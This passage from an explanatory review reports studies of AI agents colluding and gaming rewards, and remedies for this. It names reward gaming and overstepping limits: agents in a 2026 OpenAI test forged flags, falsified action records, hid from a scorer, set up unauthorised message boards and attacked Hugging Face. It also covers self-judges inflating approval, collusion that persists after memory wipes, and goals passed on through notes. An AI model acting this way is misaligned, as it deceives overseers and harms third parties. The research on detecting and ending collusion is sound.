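Zhou also had models judge their own answers during training, without access to the correct ones. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems in a format that discouraged reasoning, and training then favoured the answers it had approved over those it had rejected. After two rounds, its approval rate had risen from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy had slipped from 21 to 20 per cent. The gap between approval and accuracy is

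(share wrong × share of wrong answers approved) − (share right × share of right answers rejected).

In one run the gap was about 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035, or 0.72. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less room for gaming. When Zhou let the models reason in writing, they were right 76 to 88 per cent of the time and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

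Because one model both wrote and judged the answers, the rise in approval could have come from more persuasive answers, a more lenient judge or both. Zhou tested this by showing the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. This copy approved 65 per cent of the wrong answers written before training and 89 per cent of those written after it, so the answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter, with a tidy layout and wrong arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correctness instead, the gap didn't grow.

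Fresh judges that had played no part in the training were also more easily fooled afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of three model families that must all approve | 44% | 55% |

Using such a panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the whole panel approved from 41 to 73 per cent. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also became easier to fool.

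The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the submitted one. Qwen3-4B then approved 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when Zhou only told it to recalculate. In a separate training run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and approved that answer only if it matched its own. It approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy did not improve. The method requires problems with a single checkable answer and a judge that can solve them. When Qwen3-1.7B judged programs this way, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points because most of its own solutions were wrong.

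### Training author and judge together

A judge that is also being trained can become more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and to judge the results. The model answered yes or no to whether a response met each requirement on a checklist, and more yeses meant a higher reward. It could therefore raise its reward by following instructions better or by saying yes more often. Its score on IFEval, a test that a fixed program can grade, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse".

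When the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, the score was still 73.8 per cent after 200 steps. That run was shorter, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the decline came from changes in the judge, beyond any gaming by the author.

Several measures made the shared judge more reliable. The researchers trained it on examples with known labels and penalised it for approving items in responses that had failed overall. This brought the score to 75.6 per cent after 100 steps, but a stronger penalty gave only 74.8. Adding recent responses on which the judge's repeated votes mostly agreed raised the score to 76.3, and taking eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0. Fixed outside judges led to much higher scores, 84.2 and 85.0 per cent after 500 steps, even though the smaller one wrongly approved about 28 per cent of unmet requirements in a separate check.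 Those judges were also larger models and the runs were longer, so independence alone may not explain the difference.

Another approach is to base the author's reward only on real results. In *V₁* (2026), one model writes programs and judges them, but the programs earn a reward only by passing true tests. This training can still fail in two ways. The judge may give every program a middling score so that it is never badly wrong, though a threshold in its reward prevents this. If the judge is also rewarded for assessing pairs of faulty programs, the model may start writing empty ones, because they are easy to recognise as wrong. This would look like collusion if two separate agents did it, but here a single model receives both rewards and is giving up one to earn more of the other.

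## Experiments on ending collusion

An operator whose agents collude can replace one of them, change their rewards, erase their memories, change what they can send each other, or retrain the model they run on. Authorities use similar remedies against human cartels. Idowu and colleagues list fines, immunity for the first member to confess, audits, changes to market rules and the rotation of officials. Their comparison of human and AI collusion is conceptual, but other researchers have tested some of these remedies on AI agents.

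Many of those tests apply a remedy from the start, before the agents have learned to collude. Cahyono let collusion form first. Pairs of agents played a shorter version of the verification game, with code-analysis tasks and two rounds of messages. Once both agents had accepted each other's work without the log for a second time, Cahyono saved the pair's history. This gave 45 histories, 15 from each of three models. Cahyono then resumed each history several times for three to five more episodes, changing one factor each time, so that every remedy was applied to the same colluding pairs.

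The table gives the share of those later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
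| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

### Stopping the reward or adding a penalty

Collusion mostly continued after rewards stopped, although pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. It mostly continued even when each episode opened with a notice that rewards had stopped and the verification rule still applied. GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell to 56 per cent, but only 8 of its 15 histories showed a decrease. Deleting the instruction to maximise reward from its prompt made no further difference. Pairs that had explicitly agreed to collude kept colluding just as the others did.

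Simple repetition does not explain why the agents kept breaking the original rule after the reward for doing so had gone. In a separate test, Cahyono cut each history before the first joint acceptance, when the record was mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, which shows that they could drop an old habit when a new rule allowed it.

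Taking 10 points from an agent for each acceptance without the log also had little effect. The penalty may have been too small. An agent that accepts good work earns 10 points and then loses them, so it is no worse off than if it had rejected the work. Rejecting earns more only when the work is bad, which is rare, and the agents had only four episodes to notice this. An audit message that named the violation worked much better for GPT-6-Luna, whose collusion rate fell in all 15 histories, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80 per cent of episodes.

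Whether collusion persists also seems to depend on the task, even for one model. Cahyono repeated most of the tests with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases. They colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop, but in only 1 of 25 after a notice. Five pairs are too few for a firm comparison.

### Penalties and new competitors in markets

Penalties had more effect on pricing agents. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the same two prompts. Garra compared three remedies:

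- a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored;
- a deduction from profit, equal to the estimated chance of detection times the seller's accumulated overcharges;
- a third seller whose prices varied at random around the competitive price.

The deduction is based on a 2005 model by Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra's sellers did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits.

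The table shows the results for the prompt that produced higher prices. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Deduction from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 |

Garra treats the estimates as exploratory because the experiment used a single model and seven runs per condition. The deduction may have worked better than Cahyono's penalty because it grew as overcharging continued and the sellers had 300 rounds to respond. To use it, a regulator must know the competitive price, which is hard to estimate in a real market. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar result for Q-learners, in which a large enough penalty on prices above the market average brought collusion close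 to zero.

The third seller lowered prices most, but it also took customers from the other two, so the drop reflects ordinary competition as well as any disruption of their coordination. The same is true of new entrants in human markets. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile phone market, where three operators had avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth entered in 2012.

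A newcomer might do more if it learned from its profits. Cahyono cites a theoretical result by Natalie Collina and co-authors that a single participant with a no-regret strategy can break algorithmic collusion. Such a seller would discover that undercutting is profitable and start doing it. The result cannot hold against every rival, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a seller who plans around a no-regret learner can keep both sellers' prices high.

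Instructions not to collude have had mixed results. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told sellers to avoid collusion without explaining how. Two patient sellers then charged 1.04 on average, 29 per cent below the study's benchmark. That implies a benchmark of about 1.47, the usual competitive price in this kind of market, so the instruction seems to have pushed prices below the competitive level. In another simulated market, which Cahyono cites, a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when the system enforced it.

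### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Competition authorities often break cartels by rewarding a member for confessing. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scheme for robots and other agents that share work. Each agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins. If *n* agents collude and one reports the others, it receives their deposits, a total of (*n* − 1)*D*.

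Liu and colleagues require this reward to be at least as large as everything a colluder would earn. Suppose there are *M* tasks, each worth a profit of *u*, and the colluders take them all and share them equally. Each then earns *Mu*/*n*, so the condition is

*D* ≥ *Mu* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Collusion is hardest to end when there are two colluders, because a reporter then collects only one deposit. The deposit must be at least *Mu*/2, which is half the profit from all the work in the system. If colluders also save effort by skipping work, the deposit must be larger.

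The main simulation had 1,000 tasks worth 100 each. If the work cost nothing, the theorem's bound would be 50,000, but the deposit was only 1,000, so the theorem does not explain the simulation's success. The bound may be stricter than necessary, because it compares the reward with a colluder's whole income, even though an agent that reports collusion could keep earning money honestly.

The scheme also requires an honest manager that can verify reports, which it does by watching whether the accused agents behave as the reporter predicted. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and only if it arrives before the collusion does damage. The reporter must stay anonymous, or the other colluders could retaliate.

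To discourage false accusations, a reporter also stakes an amount *D* that it loses if the manager rejects the report. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes lying unprofitable. But the reward grows with the deposit too. If the manager wrongly accepts a false report with probability *q*, the liar expects to gain

*q*(*n* − 1)*D* − (1 − *q*)*D*,

which is positive whenever *q* is greater than 1/*n*, whatever the deposit. A liar who claims to be one of five colluders would profit if the manager believed more than one such report in five. Accurate verification is therefore essential.

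In the main simulation, the researchers chose which agents colluded and which reported, so it shows the resulting payments but not whether agents would choose to report. In a separate test, language models made the choice. All of them colluded without a deposit. With a deposit of 1,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding, while DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded 63 per cent of the time and needed a deposit of 2,000 to stop. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at 1,000 rose to 85 per cent. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised GPT-5.4's collusion rate from 53 to 67 per cent.

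These agents knew the payment rules and faced an explicit choice. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may collude without representing what it does as collusion, in which case it has nothing to report. They also warn that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, and that future penalties do little to deter an agent that its owner can copy or reset. Paying for reports may not always be necessary, since Cahyono's colluding agents told an auditor the truth without any reward.

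Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee to guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. This removes the threat that makes grim trigger work. If sellers expect the guarantee to be honoured, they should return to competitive prices without anyone having to claim it. The argument is theoretical and applies only if a threat of punishment sustains the high prices, which was doubtful for the Q-learners described earlier.

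### Replacing an agent

Government agencies rotate staff so that officials don't become too close to the firms they regulate, and Idowu and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI agents. Cahyono tested this by wiping one agent's memory, which in effect replaced it with a newcomer under the same name.

When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected work without the log, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted such work in 73 per cent of its verdicts when it was GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent when it was DeepSeek and 56 per cent when it was Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent about its new partner made no difference.

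If the reward continued, the newcomer usually learned to accept as well. Cahyono counted how often a pair accepted jointly at least twice within five episodes. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder did so in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs with an experienced colluder and 4 of 15 without one, and DeepSeek pairs did so in every run in both conditions. When the newcomer came from a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

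Q-learners, by contrast, lost most of their price advantage when researchers paired them with strangers and stopped them from learning. The values in a Q-learner's table reflect how its old partner responded to each price, and a stranger responds differently. The language models' memory contained a more general conclusion, that a summary is enough evidence, which applied equally well to any partner.

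The difference may also come from the games. A reviewer gains by accepting whatever its partner does, but a high price is profitable only if the rival keeps its price high too. In a small pilot, Cahyono continued three colluding markets, each with two GPT-6-Luna sellers, for ten more periods. When both sellers stayed, their prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 periods. When a newcomer replaced one of them, both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30. This suggests that a language model's collusion can depend on its partner when its profits also depend on that partner. Replacing a seller did not help buyers, though, because newcomers tended to start with prices above the monopoly level.

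### Erasing memory

Wiping both agents' memories and stopping the reward ended collusion in every history. Wiping their memories while the reward continued left them with a reason to learn to collude again. DeepSeek pairs soon colluded as often as pairs with one newcomer, while the other two models did so less often.

Erasing part of the memory was less reliable. In separate tests with the reward stopped, Cahyono deleted the agents' past messages, their private notes and the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Deleting the messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45 per cent for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. With the private notes deleted, all three models still colluded in at least 66 per cent of episodes. The agents could apparently relearn to collude from the remaining records.

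Five GPT-6-Luna pairs also played with a memory limited to the most recent episodes. When they remembered five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and by the fifth episode after the reward stopped, no agent accepted. Remembering unrewarded episodes in which they had kept colluding was not enough to sustain the collusion.

In another setting, disabling memory was not enough. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave one agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not yet act on, such as deleting a team's only copy of its documentation. A later agent with ordinary instructions carried out the goal in 71 per cent of runs after reading the first agent's notes. The rate fell to 34 per cent when another model screened the notes. It was still 11 per cent when the researchers removed the memory tool, because the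 first agent often left its instructions in ordinary files.

These results are compatible with Cahyono's. Wiping both agents' memories removed every record that could have preserved the habit, whereas removing the memory tool left the file system in place. An operator who wants to reset agents would therefore have to find every place where they can leave notes. Das and colleagues also found that screening worked better against openly harmful goals than against those that read like ordinary policies. A reviewer's note that a summary is sufficient evidence would be easy to mistake for a sensible lesson. But in the experiment, researchers put the goal into a single agent's prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about collusion.

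### Repairing the channel

Cahyono also removed the conflict between the verification rule and the message limit by announcing that agents could now send complete logs, and then planted faults in one agent's work. Colluding agents accepted few of the faulty pieces: 0 of 45 for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The change worked immediately and did not require anyone to detect a violation.

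This is the most encouraging of Cahyono's results, but the test included only faulty work. An agent that rejected everything would have done just as well, so the test does not show how readily the agents would have approved good work after reading its log. The researchers also knew the cause of the collusion because they had built it into the game. An operator might find the cause much harder to identify.

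The reviewers colluded partly because they had too little information, so the repair gave them more. In markets, authorities often do the opposite and limit what competitors can learn about each other, because sellers need that information to collude. For example, authorities may prefer sealed bids to open auctions, because a cartel member can then undercut the others without their noticing until it is too late. Whether a channel should carry more information or less therefore depends on what the agents use it for.

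### Training the reviewer

Changing the channel may not be enough for every model. When the log could get through, the untrained Qwen agents that Luo and colleagues studied still often accepted work without it. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the model itself, using a training method they call PROVE. The agents kept their memories and received the same points and feedback in the game as before. Only the reward used to adjust the model's weights was different:

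| Evidence | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

An agent that accepts work without checking the log loses a point even if the work is correct. Rejecting without checking the log earns 0 points, less than the 1 point for checking it and judging correctly. Unlike the penalty for accepting bad work, this reward needs no adjustment as agents become more accurate.

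A ten-episode run contains hundreds of calls to the model but only 20 verdicts. If training gave every call the same total reward, it could reinforce a bad acceptance just because the rest of the run went well. PROVE instead rewards each call for the result it affects most directly:

- A verdict receives its own reward from the table.
- A message receives the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because it affects what each can check.
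- A private note receives the reward for the agent's next verdict.
- A call made while working on a task receives +1 if the agent's answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

The method then compares each call with the corresponding call in three other runs of the same tasks, and makes the better ones more likely. After four rounds of training, agents rewarded for their work on tasks solved 86.7 per cent of them and colluded in 8.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 80.8 per cent and 25 per cent for agents without this reward.

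Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B for twelve rounds, on 192 runs of six episodes each, and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes. In the version of the game without room for the log, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. Task success across both versions was 87.0 per cent before training and 86.5 per cent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of training persisted in later episodes than the agents had practised, with a reworded rule, and with message limits halved or doubled.

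The trained agents were told more than three times as often as the untrained ones that their rejections were wrong, because they kept rejecting. They still wrote some notes that relaxed the rule, but they accepted in the next episode after only 9 per cent of those notes, compared with 72 per cent before training. A trained agent paired with an untrained peer also accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, so the training is useful even if an operator can train only one of the two.

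It is less clear that training made the agents better at finding faults. Over both versions of the game, the share of defective work they rejected rose from 25.0 to 70.4 per cent. But an agent that follows the rule rejects all work, good or bad, when the log cannot get through. In the version with room for the log, Luo and colleagues' figures imply that untrained agents rejected 8 of 26 pieces of defective work and trained agents rejected 13 of 28. That is some improvement, but the number of cases is small. The trained agents accepted 92.3 per cent of work whose complete log had arrived, almost the same share as before training, so they had not become indiscriminately strict.

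PROVE has been tested in only one environment, with one model and a small sample of ten task sequences. It also depends on a rule that requires evidence a program can check. A program can verify that a complete log arrived or that the required tests passed, but not that a reviewer read an argument carefully or weighed conflicting evidence fairly. Agents must also be unable to tamper with the check, because an agent that could forge a log would be rewarded for evidence it hadn't provided. Luo and colleagues suggest using signed records of tool calls or logs that agents cannot edit, but they have not yet tested the method with either.

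## Observations of deployed systems

The remedies in the previous section depend on somebody knowing which agents are involved. In a real market, outsiders often cannot tell which firms use pricing software, let alone whether two programs are colluding, so researchers have to infer both from prices. Language-model agents leave much fuller records, including their messages and written reasoning, but companies rarely let outsiders read them.

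### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and websites and satnavs pass the prices on to drivers. Rivals can therefore see a price cut almost at once, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

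No public register lists the stations that use the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the paper's authors, explain in a summary of the same title how the team inferred it. They looked for sudden changes in four habits of each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how quickly it reacted to a competitor's price change;
- how strongly it responded to shocks in the price of crude oil;
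- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each habit, they tested successive weeks as possible turning points and kept the week with the strongest statistical evidence. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its turning points fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this criterion, most of them in the summer of 2017.

The test will misclassify some stations. If one station installs the software and starts changing its prices all day, a neighbour that hasn't bought it may react faster and more often, and so look as if it had. Random errors would usually make the software's effect look smaller than it is. But these errors aren't random, because they can happen only where stations have rivals, which is also where the main results come from.

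Comparing adopters with other stations could also mislead because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. If a brand's headquarters subsidises it, the brand's stations become more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 per cent. The estimate would be wrong if the brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

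### Stations with and without a rival

Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins only for stations with competition. Software can raise margins without collusion, for example by predicting demand better, but better predictions should also help stations with no competitors nearby.

An earlier version, the 2021 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues, used three markers of adoption instead of four and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, so its figures differ from the final ones. Adopters with a competitor in the same postcode gained an average of 0.9 cents a litre, while those without one had no significant change in their average margin, and their highest prices fell.

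Markets with exactly two stations are more informative. Average margins stayed the same if only one station adopted, but if both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, compared with markets where neither had. Prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The final version also includes markets with three stations, and Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40 per cent where every station had adopted. They note that this is similar to the estimated effect of human coordination in petrol markets.

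In the working paper, margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the programs needed to learn to collude. The simulated Q-learners would have needed years, but commercial programs start with historical data, so they could plausibly learn faster. The delay could also have occurred because station owners gradually came to trust the software and let it charge more, though this is less likely if vendors are right that most customers let it run without intervention. Most stations that adopted the software did so in mid-2017, and the working paper's data end in December 2018, so a delay of a year leaves only about six months of higher margins to observe.

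### How the stations reacted to each other

Once both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after the other did, but not more likely to respond to a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always cuts its price too.

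This looks more like deterrence than the behaviour of the simulated Q-learners did, since they also cut their prices when a rival raised its own. But nobody could hold the stations' software fixed and calculate whether a better undercutting strategy would have been profitable. The stations may have stopped trying to undercut each other, as in the lock-in Chica and colleagues describe.

The researchers could not observe which software each station ran, so the two stations may also have used the same program. If both bought it from one vendor, and the program used data from both, it could have coordinated their prices. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. It would harm drivers just as much, but one system would be setting both prices, rather than two agents learning from each other's reactions. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software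 to find out, but say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. In the United States, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits by 2023 alleging a hub-and-spoke arrangement involving RealPage, whose software sets rents. They claimed that it let landlords coordinate.

### Amazon and online retail

Many Amazon sellers use programs that adjust their prices automatically. Lee cites a 2022 study by Musolff that found patterns in these adjustments consistent with tacit collusion. Records of price changes can establish how the programs react to one another, but not whether a program reacts to discourage undercutting or because the reaction earns the most at that moment.

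Brown and MacKay studied a case in which the second explanation is enough. Their evidence comes from online retailers of medicines, and they argue that prices rise for all sellers when some can change their prices faster than others. To see why, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price.

If the two sellers choose their prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. Suppose instead that seller 1 can set its price only in the morning, and seller 2 can respond an hour later. Seller 2's most profitable price is 3 plus a quarter of seller 1's price. Seller 1 knows that if it cuts its price, seller 2 will cut too, so it has less to gain from a low price. Seller 1's most profitable price is therefore about 4.29, and seller 2 responds by charging 4.07. Seller 1 earns 32.1 and seller 2 earns 33.2, so both gain at the buyers' expense, and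 the faster seller gains more.

Seller 2 chooses the price that earns it the most, given what seller 1 has charged. It does not punish seller 1, so this would not be collusion under Harrington's definition. The same mechanism does not easily explain the petrol results, though, because margins stayed the same when only one of two stations had adopted the software. Fast software on both sides might still weaken competition without any punishment.

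The right remedy for low bids depends on their cause, which can be hard to identify. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) simulated several kinds of bidding program. Low bids could come from programs that had explored too little, were spreading a fixed budget over many auctions, or had learned to punish rivals, and the seller's revenue alone was not enough to tell these causes apart. When winners paid their own bid instead of the second-highest bid, one type of learning program bid less, but programs with a fixed budget bid more. An auction house that mistook careful budgeting for collusion could therefore lose revenue by changing its rules.

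### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research, and OpenAI let them read the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed public account of agents exploiting a reward together.

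The test was a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proved success. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because nobody could obtain the flag this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the messages METR could classify, about 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked questions or made requests, and 6,700 reported results.

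Most of what the agents shared was about cheating. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they had a general method of producing correct flags within four hours. The method worked even for programs they could not exploit. This is reward gaming because a flag was meant to show that an agent had a working attack on the program, and the agents could now produce flags without one. Their instructions said that only the specified flaw would count.

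However, the agents believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them if they had obtained the flag by other means. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to exploit, some tried to find out how the scorer worked, and others tried to falsify their records. OpenAI's version of the test did not actually check how agents had obtained the flag, so they could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting it.

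### Why the agents attacked

The attack began as part of the agents' search for information about the scorer. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would include records of earlier tests. About 700 agents took part. To find out why they joined, METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
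|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping their peers | 21 |

METR judged that about 60 per cent of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Many agents did look for answers that would let them pass the test, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July, but this seems to have been the main aim of only a minority. METR did not check the classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent could also look for records of earlier attempts in order to learn how the scorer worked.

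### Cooperation at an agent's own expense

The theory of repeated games, in which cooperation depends on later gains or punishments, does not explain the agents' cooperation very well. METR found only a few cases in which agents traded favours and did not notice agents exploiting others' work without contributing.

Several agents risked failing their own tasks by ending their runs early so that the others could learn what happened when the scorer started. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, and others urged it to go ahead. It thought it would be disqualified because it had already seen its flag, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent called off a similar experiment because it put the possible benefit at under 5 per cent and the risk to its own result at perhaps more than 20 per cent.

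Foxabbott and colleagues' definition requires every colluder to gain, so it would exclude agents that sacrificed their own chances. But these agents clearly acted together. METR could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read and acted on them. While it was running, one especially active agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

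The agents' shared origins may explain much of this. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. Agents with the same training and problem might not need threats or payments to work together.

### What the agents knew

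Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part, but refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

This is strong evidence that the agents intended to cheat and knew they lacked permission, but there is less evidence that they meant to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that company's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt adds that agents that tampered with their records were targeting the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI's post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of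 their tasks.

The agents' written reasoning may be more trustworthy than usual because they seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. They tried to alter the record of their actions but apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its action, which is why Lee considers the notes of pricing agents weak evidence.

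### A reset that did not last

The incident also included an unplanned test of erasing the agents' memory. In late June, agents were already leaving messages for each other on the same internal system. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced that system with a fresh copy, which deleted the messages, and restarted the tests the next day. Some agents were communicating again about 20 hours after the first of the new agents began work, and the main message board appeared a few hours later.

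Some of Cahyono's pairs likewise learned to collude again after a memory wipe if the reward continued. OpenAI's agents still had impossible tasks and could still reach one another. The model itself may also have acquired the habit. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but METR did not investigate how this tendency arose. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

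### How far the records can be trusted

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of this themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the copies had lied but could not rule it out.

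The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain actions or results that differ from what happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its questions with METR, and could remove confidential information. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other compensation. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

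OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally limit its use for hacking. The incident harmed Hugging Face, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary customers' agents would do the same.

### Prices and messages as evidence

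Unlike the incident, the petrol study had a comparison group. Some markets had two adopters, some had one and some had none, so Assad and colleagues could estimate the software's effect on margins. Nobody ran the ExploitGym tasks with the same agents and no message board, so METR could not measure how much communication increased cheating. METR judged that some of the group's achievements were probably beyond any single agent, but agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

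The incident records are also highly selective. Investigators examined them because an attack had taken place, and OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them were among the 1,200 that took part. The 90 per cent that joined the attack is therefore a share only of agents that were already cooperating without permission, many of which had impossible tasks.

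Price data cannot show why a program matched a rival's price cut, or whether one vendor's software set both prices. Logs from the pricing software could help answer both questions if someone examined them. OpenAI had extensive records of its agents, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack.

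## Tests of monitors for collusion

A company that keeps full records of its agents still has to find collusion in those records, and the warning signs that OpenAI missed suggest that this is hard. Some automatic monitors use only the agents' actions and the results, while others use the agents' messages or the activity inside the models as they write.

### Auditing a seller's price records

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit for pricing programs that doesn't require the regulator to read a program's code or run it on invented market conditions. The code may contain trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. A program could also pass tests that use invented conditions, such as the forced-undercutting test, and still collude in the real market, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but polluted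 more on the road.

The program records its own prices and sales, and the regulator uses them to estimate the seller's calibrated regret, also called swap regret. This is the extra profit per round that the seller would have made by replacing each price it used with the best alternative. The seller passes if the estimated regret is close to zero.

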